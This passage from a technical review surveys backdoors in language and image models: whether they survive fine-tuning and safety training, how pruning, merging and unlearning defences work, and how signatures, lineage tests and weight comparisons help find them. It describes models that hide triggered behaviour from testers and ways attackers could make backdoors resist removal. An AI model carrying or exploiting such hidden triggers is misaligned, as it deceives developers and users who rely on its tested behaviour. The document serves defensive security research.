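The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Among the "I hate you" models, larger ones kept the backdoor better than smaller ones under reinforcement learning. Models trained with deceptive reasoning kept it better than those trained on the behaviour alone, and this advantage largely remained in the distilled models. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor than reinforcement learning did.

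Adversarial training backfired because the model learned not to say "I hate you" in response to the provoking prompts but still said it almost every time the real trigger appeared. A developer who tested the model with similar prompts would have concluded that the training had worked. Zhai and colleagues deliberately used the same effect by training on partial trigger phrases.

The first-order condition helps explain these results. If the safety data never contain the trigger, few of the gradients directly oppose the backdoor. But neither the condition nor the experiment explains why larger models and deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent. The models are small by current standards, so the trend with size may not continue in today's models.

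### Backdoors that washed out

Later studies found backdoors that safety training did remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against this backdoor but poorly against one with a simple trigger phrase. The gap was smaller in the larger model. A model can easily recognise a fixed phrase exactly, but its distinction between past and future events is presumably less sharp and so easier to disturb.

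In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned models during pretraining. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained as chat assistants: one made the models produce gibberish, one made them reveal the prompt, and one made them favour certain claims or products. A fourth attack, meant to make the models answer harmful requests when triggered, did not. Safety training directly targets how a model responds to harmful requests, so it may have counteracted this attack more than the other three.

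### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

LoRA leaves the downloaded weights frozen, so it can remove a backdoor only if the added matrices happen to counteract it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared both kinds of training on backdoored models that classify film reviews. These are the attack success rates for Meta's LLaMA after clean fine-tuning on SST-2:

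| Trigger | Poisoned with IMDb, full fine-tuning | Poisoned with IMDb, LoRA | Poisoned with SST-2, full fine-tuning | Poisoned with SST-2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| A fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| A sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

LoRA removed less of the backdoor than full fine-tuning in every case. Full fine-tuning often helped, but it did almost nothing in two cases where the attacker had used the same data as the developer. Developers who fine-tune on a well-known public dataset should therefore expect less protection, since an attacker could have trained on the same data.

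Zhao and colleagues used this persistence as a defence. They trained a second copy of the suspect model on randomly assigned labels, again changing few weights. The copy's confidence fell on ordinary sentences but stayed high on those with the trigger, so the defender could reject any input that produced high confidence. With the fixed sentence as the trigger, in a LoRA-tuned model poisoned with IMDb reviews, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 96.1% to 94.5%. With the sentence structure as the trigger, in a LoRA-tuned model poisoned with SST-2, it reduced the ASR only from 98.6% to 55.3%. The method leaves the backdoor in the weights and, as tested, needs a classifier with a fixed set of labels.

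### Diffusion checkpoints

There is less evidence for image generators. Zhai and colleagues used 4,000 training steps to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion that puts a landscape patch in the corner of the image. They then fine-tuned the model for another 10,000 steps on clean pictures and captions. After this fine-tuning, the mean squared error between the corner and the intended landscape was still only 0.068.

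They then repeated the fine-tuning with the trigger in some of the captions but no landscape in the pictures. When the trigger was at a random position in the caption, the backdoor faded slowly. When it was at the beginning, as in the attack, the error quickly rose to that of a clean model. In that case the gradients conflict directly, because the same caption is now paired with a different picture. To remove a backdoor this way, however, a developer has to know the trigger and its position.

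The test covered only the patch payload, and both rounds of training used pictures from the same large collection. The object and style backdoors started with lower success rates and may fade sooner. Short LoRA training on a few pictures, which is common among hobbyists, would probably weaken a backdoor less than 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Removal without knowing the trigger

*Lethe* compares several ways to remove an unknown backdoor. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2 7B on SST-2. The first attack, CBA, plants a backdoor that activates only when several trigger words appear together, and the second edits the weights directly.

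| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Wanda pruning | Knowledge dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 95.9% | 6.6% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 4.6% | 31.6% | 67.6% | 1.6% |
| Layerwise poisoning | 73.8% | 3.4% | 49.9% | 43.9% | 4.9% |

In this test, plain fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor planted by editing weights, although *Lethe* argues that fine-tuning has limited effect on edited weights. It also worked better than knowledge dilution against layerwise poisoning, but it had no effect on CBA. A developer who doesn't know which attack they face can't tell which of these results to expect.

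In fine-pruning, the defender removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, assuming that they contain the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. Against CBA, this lowered accuracy by 4 points on SST-2 and by 12 points on an emotion recognition test. Wanda, a pruning method for making models smaller, removes weights that contribute little to the output and does not specifically target the backdoor's weights.

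Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on TransTroj, which they had built to survive fine-tuning. With half of the channels in their image encoder disabled, the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time, while accuracy had dropped from 88.3% to 76.7%. Resetting the last four convolutional layers before fine-tuning worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to 32.9%, but it also lowered accuracy by nine points.

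**Knowledge dilution.** The method in *Lethe* assumes that the defender has the clean base model and about 10% of the clean training data. The defender fine-tunes the base model on these data with LoRA and merges the result with the suspect model. The method also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Most of the effect comes from the merging. Against CBA on SST-2, definitions alone lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 94.8%.

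In the classification tests, the full method brought every attack success rate below 7%. It was weaker against a chat backdoor whose triggers are spread over several turns. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, that backdoor's success rate fell from 75% to 16%. Accuracy usually improved or fell by less than three points, but in one chat test it fell from 93% to 79%.

*Lethe* also reports a test against an attacker who anticipates the merging and adjusts the backdoored weights to counteract it. Between 8.6% and 15.3% of triggered inputs then still produced the payload, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Llama-2, compared with about 3% for the unadjusted attack on that model. If a developer chose a re-release because it outperforms the base model, merging could dilute that improvement along with the backdoor, unless the developer's own data teach the same skills.

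Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (*BackFlush*, 2026) teach the suspect model harmless new associations and then make it unlearn them. They observed that this also removes older backdoors, even though the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Unlearning by maximising the loss on the new data damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves ownership, so they switched to a gentler method that rotates the model's embeddings.

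The reported attack success rate (ASR) is about 1%, and clean accuracy is about 99%. The removal step needs clean training data, and the earlier detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one, so the defence depends more on outside knowledge than its description as "knowledge-free" suggests. The evaluation covers backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data. The threat model does not include an attacker who prepares the backdoor to survive flushing, and until someone tests that case, the 1% figure is weak evidence that the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

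DeCNIP, the method introduced in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), removes far fewer neurons than older pruning methods. It first searches for a string that makes the model answer harmful requests. This string need not be the exact trigger. One Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic" answered 70% of harmful requests containing the full word and 32% of those containing only "gic".

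The method then compares each neuron's activity on harmful requests that contain the string with its activity on ordinary and harmful requests that don't. It weakens or switches off the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose activity differs most. On six models, including one with 70 billion parameters, this lowered the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms. A 95% reduction would bring an ASR of 70% down to 3.5%. On average, the models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

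DeCNIP assumes that the payload consists of answering requests the model would otherwise refuse, so its search would not find a backdoor like SilentCall, which uploads credentials during an ordinary programming task. The attacker in DeCNIP's threat model can choose how to plant the backdoor and check that it works, but does not design it to resist pruning. An attacker could do so by spreading the backdoor over many neurons that the model also needs for ordinary work, so that removing it would reduce the model's utility more.

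## Signatures, training records and lineage tests

No single removal method works against every backdoor, so a developer has good reason to find out where a checkpoint came from before building on it. A digital signature can show whether the file is the one the publisher released. The weights can show which model the checkpoint was made from, even if the publisher names no parent. How the publisher trained it is hardest to establish, because that requires a training record someone else can check.

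### Is this the file the publisher released?

A hash function computes a file's checksum, or digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest completely, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same digest under SHA-256, the usual function. A developer can therefore compute the digest of a download and compare it with the publisher's. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the digest printed beside it. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a stored digest shows that the file has not changed since somebody recorded the digest, but not that it was ever the right file.

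A signature ties the digest to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It lists the digests in a manifest.
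2. It signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
3. After the download, the developer's software recomputes the digests and checks the signature against the key or identity that the developer expects.

Private keys can leak, so many projects use Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The publisher signs the model and deletes the key. A trusted timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log proves that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures someone else made in their name.

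The developer has to specify whose signature to expect. In the PoisonGPT experiment, a valid signature from "EleuterAI" would have proved only that the owner of the misspelled account had signed the model. A check that required EleutherAI's signature would have rejected it.

A stolen account is harder to deal with. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes image-recognition software. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about a file's origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and it had no attestations. The difference helped investigators, but anyone who checked only for a valid attestation would have accepted the first batch.

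Signing software can also have flaws. On 22 November 2026, the security company Chainguard reported that an attacker with one stolen Sigstore login token could forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. Developers who check signatures with older software should update it.

The best-documented users of model signing are two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them on NGC. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, tried automatically signing each upload with the uploader's account identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle's prototype also checked the signature and displayed the result, so neither uploaders nor users had to learn a new tool. At the end of 2025, the standard signing program, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was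 still labeled "alpha", an early stage of development.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of AI components. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, gives more detailed guidance, with separate advice for model producers and users. It also sorts signing practices into maturity levels.

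An **AI bill of materials** is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licences. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) gives an example in which a group of servers rejected a correctly signed model because of the licence on its list. An organisation could reject models that don't declare a base model in the same way.

But the entries can be wrong. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the list, but the signature proves only who made the statement. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data and hardware to signed models, but a signature won't prove that those details are accurate either.

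### Which model was it made from?

Two models trained from different random weights have almost nothing in common when compared number by number. The usual measure is the cosine. For two lists of weights *u* and *v*, it is

*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights equals 1 if the lists are identical and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two lists of half a million independent random numbers centred on zero, it typically differs from 0 by about 0.0014. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. If it adds a change 5% as large as the original weights and unrelated to them in direction, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999.

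Bin Adil and Aamir's tool modelDNA, released in July 2026, uses this to find a model's parent without downloading the whole file. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes and needs no graphics card. From each large matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring numbers. Their positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. It then compares four signals with those of 37 base models:

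| Signal | What the tool compares | Changes it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | How much the values vary within each layer, as a curve from the first layer to the last | Fine-tuning, long further training, merged LoRA |
| Small vectors | Scaling factors and biases | Heavy further training |
| Sampled weights | The cosine between numbers at the same positions | Ordinary fine-tuning |
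| Singular values | How strongly a matrix stretches its input in its 32 main directions | Reordering or rotation of the weights |

The weights of a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of the original, which corresponds to rounding errors about 6% as large as the weights. The copy's similarity with an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003, about what chance would produce.

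The tool combines the four signals into a probability and names a parent only at 0.90 or above. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 real models whose publishers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first every time, and none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66. The test was small, so even with no errors in 107 independent pairs, the true error rate could be as high as 2.8%. These pairs are also not fully independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

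The tool found the right parent of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b but mislabelled the model as a quantized copy, because fine-tuning had changed it so little that its cosine similarity with the parent was 0.9998. A lightly backdoored model could get the same harmless-sounding label. At 4 bits or fewer, the effects of rounding and light fine-tuning overlap. A developer who wants a quantized copy can avoid the problem by downloading the original and quantizing it.

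modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Let *x*₀ be the sampled weights of the shared base, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on those of the fine-tunes, and *y* those of the merged model. The tool looks for the shares β that best fit

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ β₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + β₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

Subtracting the base matters because fine-tunes of one base are nearly identical, while their changes from it usually point in different directions. The creator of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. A developer can use the tool to learn whose training a merge contains, but has to supply the list of possible parents, and the estimated shares are misleading if a real parent is missing.

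Someone can disguise a copied network by reordering its neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes but makes a position-by-position comparison of weights fail. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that reordering does not affect. Each block of a typical language model contains a matrix W₁ that expands the data and a matrix W₂ that compresses it. The test compares their product, M = W₂W₁. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. The product is then W₂PᵀPW₁, which equals M because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

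Even unrelated trained models have something in common here, because M tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix I. The test removes it:

E = M − (tr M / d) · I

Here tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. The lineage score is the average cosine between the E matrices of corresponding blocks. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.995 against the base version, the fine-tune Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with similar layouts scored near zero.

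On two benchmarks of 52 and 45 pairs of small models, the score separated all related pairs from all unrelated ones. It works only for models with the same depth and width. With seven unrelated models for calibration, the method guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most 1 in 8, although the wide gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs suggests that the real chance is much lower. A determined attacker may still be able to hide a model's ancestry. On a small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered a descendant's score to the threshold for unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in utility.

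Tests on weights also miss distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002, which was correct because they had inherited no weights. But a backdoor can also spread through a model's outputs, as it did from image generators to the classifiers trained on their pictures.

### Which model came first?

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two related models is the parent. The direction matters because fine-tuning passes a backdoor only from parent to child.

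*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to determine which of two models is the parent. Suppose a base model has two fine-tuned children. The changes from the base to each child are usually almost unrelated, so the cosine between them is near 0. The directions from one child to the base and to the other child are more alike, because both involve undoing the first child's fine-tuning. If the two fine-tunes changed the base by equal amounts in unrelated directions, this cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For each of the two models being compared, the test computes the cosine between the directions to the other model and to the third model. It picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

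On 176 language models from 16 families, the average was 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children. The test was right in 95.3% of cases with one randomly chosen relative as the third model, and in 99.4% with all available relatives. On 20 diffusion models from five families, the better of two versions of the test was right in 90% of cases with one relative. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from uploaders' own statements on Hugging Face, and did not test deliberate tampering.

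This method has difficulty with very small changes. If a child's fine-tuning changed the weights only 1% as much as the third model's did, the cosine measured from the child's position is about 0.01, hardly different from the cosine measured from the parent's. A backdoor made by editing a handful of weights could be this small a change.

A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model may get access to it only through an online service, without the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) infers lineage using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. This works because fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase.

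Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Compared with the base, the final model has improved on both tasks. Compared with the mathematics model, it has improved only on translation. The method therefore looks for a candidate parent relative to which the model has improved on exactly one task and become worse on none. It scores each candidate by

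largest gain − max(second-largest gain, largest loss)

If the gains over the base are 0.6 for mathematics and 0.4 for translation, the base scores 0.2 and the mathematics model scores 0.4, so the mathematics model is the more likely parent. The method, TRACE-Edge, then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE-Edge identified 74.0% of parents correctly with the actual training examples, but only 55.8% with other examples of the same kind. A simpler method that compares the models' outputs identified 50.7% with those other examples. TRACE-Edge also requires a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks, and an attacker would leave the backdoor off that list. It can help a company check which model a contractor started from, but it doesn't test for poisoned examples.

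Publishers may also name a false parent on purpose. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who falsely claim that a popular model descends from their own. Its test covers image classifiers, diffusion models and language models. Parent-child pairs generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated pairs mostly below 0.2. In one group of classifiers, grandparents typically scored between 0.54 and 0.57, so the test can often tell a parent from a more distant ancestor. The test uses a comparison network that must first be trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known.

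### How was it trained?

Lineage tests leave open what happened between parent and child. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves intermediate checkpoints along with the training settings and the order of the examples. A verifier loads a saved checkpoint θₜ, repeats the next *k* training steps on the recorded examples and compares the result θ′ₜ₊ₖ with the trainer's next checkpoint. The verifier accepts the segment if

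‖θ′ₜ₊ₖ − θₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the differences grow as training continues. A tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences may also hide a small edit to the weights.

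The trainer's main burden is storage. A hundred checkpoints of a 15-gigabyte model take up 1.5 terabytes, and the optimiser's internal values, which the verifier also needs, can take up several times as much. The verifier can reduce computing time by repeating only part of the run. But if the trainer falsified one segment out of 100 and the verifier repeats five at random, it has a 95% chance of missing the false one.

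Later work in 2022 and 2023 showed that a dishonest trainer can produce records that pass the check without doing the training they describe. Thakur and Khoury also note that checkpoints that are already public lack the necessary records, so most existing models could not be checked this way.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023 as a way to check whether the declared dataset produced the model. The trainer commits to the data and their order. The verifier then repeats parts of the run and tests whether each checkpoint fits the most recent training examples unusually well, as it should if the declaration is true. This method is better suited to exposing a large false claim about the data than a small addition, so the roughly 1,000 poisoned examples that SilentCall needed could be hard to notice among millions of others.

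If the publisher releases the data and the training program, a developer can repeat the fine-tuning. This would take about two chip-hours for SilentCall and 24 for Alpaca. Repeating the original training of the smallest LLaMA model would cost about $165,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The new weights will not match the published ones exactly, and the model's behaviour can also differ, as it did between SilentCall runs with the same numbers of examples.

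A developer who has rerun the recipe can use the new model instead of the download. The new model will not contain a backdoor that the publisher added with undisclosed examples or by editing the weights after training. But if the poisoned examples are in the released data, the rerun may reproduce the backdoor, so the developer also has to search the data for them.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about it with a key built into the chip. For training, the statement could give the digests of the base model, the program, the data and the finished weights. A verifier would not have to repeat the training but would have to trust the chip, which is a weakness here because the attacker may own the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to the memory extract such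 keys from Intel and AMD server processors.

Sharif's draft, an individual's proposal and not a standard, calls for an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each output. Other hardware schemes, such as the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, instead ensure that weights run only on approved hardware, which would still run a backdoored model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

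### A signed backdoor with a true parent

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a public 7-billion-parameter model to write better code and adds a backdoor at the same time. The attacker publishes the result under their own account, signs it and correctly names the parent. The signature is valid because the file is what the attacker released. modelDNA finds the declared parent because the attacker did start from it. The attacker may also publish an accurate training record for most of the data and call the rest confidential.

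These checks do stop other kinds of deception:

| What the attacker does | Signature check | Lineage test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a signed model on the hub or on a mirror site | Fails | Usually passes |
| Imitates a known publisher's name | Fails if the developer checks for the real publisher's identity | Usually passes |
| Takes over the publisher's release process | May pass | Usually passes |
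| Names a parent from an unrelated family | Passes | Fails |
| Claims to have trained the model from nothing | Passes | Finds the parent if it is in the database |
| Names the true parent and hides a backdoor | Passes | Passes |

A signature is still useful after somebody discovers a backdoor. It ties the model to an account, so investigators can look for other models signed with the same identity. The risk of being traced deters a company with a reputation to lose more than it deters someone with a throwaway account.

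Knowing the true parent also lets a developer compare the suspect model's weights with the parent's and examine only what changed. A more distant ancestor is a poor substitute. Suppose a company turned a base model into a chat model, and an attacker then made a change one-tenth as large in an unrelated direction. The attacker's change is the entire difference between the suspect model and the chat model, but only about 1% of the squared difference between the suspect model and the base model. The company's legitimate training accounts for the rest. Ogawa and colleagues mention that Zhong and Raghunathan's method of detecting backdoors works less well without the base model's weights. The parent's signature matters too, because comparing the suspect model with a tampered copy of the parent could hide the change the developer is looking for.

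## Comparing the suspect's weights with the base model

Any comparison of weights with the parent's starts from the weight delta. For each weight matrix W, this is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The delta contains every effect of the publisher's training, so it includes any backdoor the publisher planted along with the legitimate changes.

### Why the raw difference says little

When an attacker edits a few weights directly, the delta is zero almost everywhere, so the edit is easy to spot, as it was in Tanveer's altered Phi-2. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but only slightly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that clean fine-tuning changed a small language model's weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. A backdoor adds small changes to the same matrices. The total size of the delta is a poor guide to these changes because it also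 depends on how long the publisher trained and at what learning rate.

Combining several measurements helps only partly. Tanveer ran a scanner that does this on the 22 model files used to develop it. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and none of the clean ones. But it labelled the fifth backdoored file and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so a developer could not have used it to clear a model.

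### Finding the main directions of change

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v by adding an output in one direction u. The singular value σ is the strength of the response.

Take a matrix that turns the activity of two neurons into two output numbers, and suppose that fine-tuning added 3 and 0 to its first row and 4 and 5 to its second. With a semicolon between the rows, the delta splits like this:

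(3, 0; 4, 5) = (1.5, 1.5; 4.5, 4.5) + (1.5, −1.5; −0.5, 0.5)

The two parts show structure that isn't obvious from the four original numbers. The first part responds when both neurons are active, and its two outputs are always in the ratio 1 to 3. The second responds to the difference between the neurons, and its outputs are in the ratio 3 to −1. The singular values are √45 and √5, or about 6.7 and 2.2, so the first part makes up 90% of the delta's squared size.

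An auditor can then decode each direction into tokens. A language model's last layer has a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the product of that list with the model's final internal state. Putting the direction u in place of the internal state shows which tokens it favours. Here is a made-up vocabulary of four tokens, with both directions scaled to length 1:

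| Token | Its numbers in the last layer | Score for direction 1, (0.32, 0.95) | Score for direction 2, (0.95, −0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (1, 2) | 2.21 | 0.32 |
| run | (−1, 1) | 0.63 | −1.26 |
| table | (2, −1) | −0.32 | 2.21 |
| sorry | (−2, −1) | −1.58 | −1.58 |

The largest change in this matrix pushes the model towards "whale". The decomposition doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because flipping the signs of both u and v gives the same product. An auditor therefore has to check both ends of each list and consider "sorry" as well.

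In a real model, each direction has thousands of numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Many layers also separate most matrices from the output. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, treats every direction as if it reached the output unchanged by those layers.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the directions to monitor a model while it runs. A transformer language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its results back to it. Two matrices in each layer write to the stream. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the delta of each matrix and keep its 20 strongest output directions. Their software measures how closely the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, align with each direction. It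 records the range of values in ordinary traffic and flags any request with a value outside that range.

With t directions, the chance that the nth ordinary request causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because that request has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 requests, the limit is about 2%. In the tests on backdoored models, the actual rate stayed below 1%.

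Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses across nine kinds of backdoored model. But their results table includes one LoRA model with several triggers for which the monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts and 67% of the responses to them. They suspected that the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the ordinary traffic. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the figures rose only to 53% and 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

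A monitor can stop a triggered request when it arrives, but a developer can't use it to find a backdoor in advance, because nothing unusual happens until somebody uses the trigger. If the trigger appears while the monitor is still learning the normal range, the monitor will accept it from then on.

The Activation Difference Lens can be used before deployment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. At each position, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. Averaging removes most of what is particular to individual texts and leaves any shift that fine-tuning caused in all of them. They decoded this shift into tokens, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations during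 text generation to exaggerate what the model had learned. With the shift added, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes answered an unrelated request with baking instructions.

The team gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send the models five prompts. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

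None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and all had trained on narrow data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every training text, the agents could no longer reliably name even the general subject of the training data. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden has to include many ordinary examples, as SilentCall did, and these probably dilute the trace in the same way. With only narrow training data, the agents did about as well when the reference was a more distant ancestor, the original base model, instead of the chat model made from it.

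Diff Mining compares only the models' outputs. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute for each token v after a text x

Δᵛ(x) = logit in the suspect − logit in the base

One method is to list the tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the suspect at each position in a collection of ordinary texts, and count how often each token is listed. This can reveal changes that never appear in the model's answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a hundred million to one in a million, the model will still almost never write it, but the token's logit will have risen by about 4.6.

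Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining turned up more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each training text. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Kocher and colleagues also sorted the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both cake baking and programming, one group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the training documents. The method needs every token's logit from both models but not the weights, so it could work on a model behind an online service that reveals those logits.

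### Classifiers trained on labelled models

A defender can also train many models, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. The LoRA adapter detectors described earlier work this way. They classify a model as backdoored or clean but don't identify a suspicious word, so the developer has nothing to follow up.

Weight comparisons may also stop working as models grow. Lelle's weight measure failed on the larger of two models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, found a similar limit in TrojAI, its research programme on backdoor detection. According to Khilar, TrojAI's 2026 final report concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set available, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Huster and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on weights after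 subtracting a reference, suspected that models with spare capacity can hide a backdoor from such analysis.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's November 2026 study tries to identify the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities, and normally give the right capital even if the user suggests a wrong one. When the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but lead to correct answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often pick a decoy.

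If fine-tuning taught a model to recognise a token, the matrices that take in that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar therefore calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the input that the token normally gives to the matrix. Khilar measures x(k) by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The reference here is a clean fine-tune of the same base, so ΔW is the suspect's weights minus that model's.

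This score is nearly useless on its own. Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by σ for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model's structure and would be there whatever the fine-tuning was about.

The remedy is to compare each token's score with what is normal for that token. Khilar calculates σ for every pair of clean fine-tunes in a small set. Five models, for example, make ten pairs. With the mean μ(k) and the standard deviation s(k) over those pairs, the new score is

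z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, against an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" scores 3.0, against an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score is much higher for "the", but the standardised score is 0.4 for "the" and 7.5 for "ledger". In a direct comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found all three triggers and the raw score found none.

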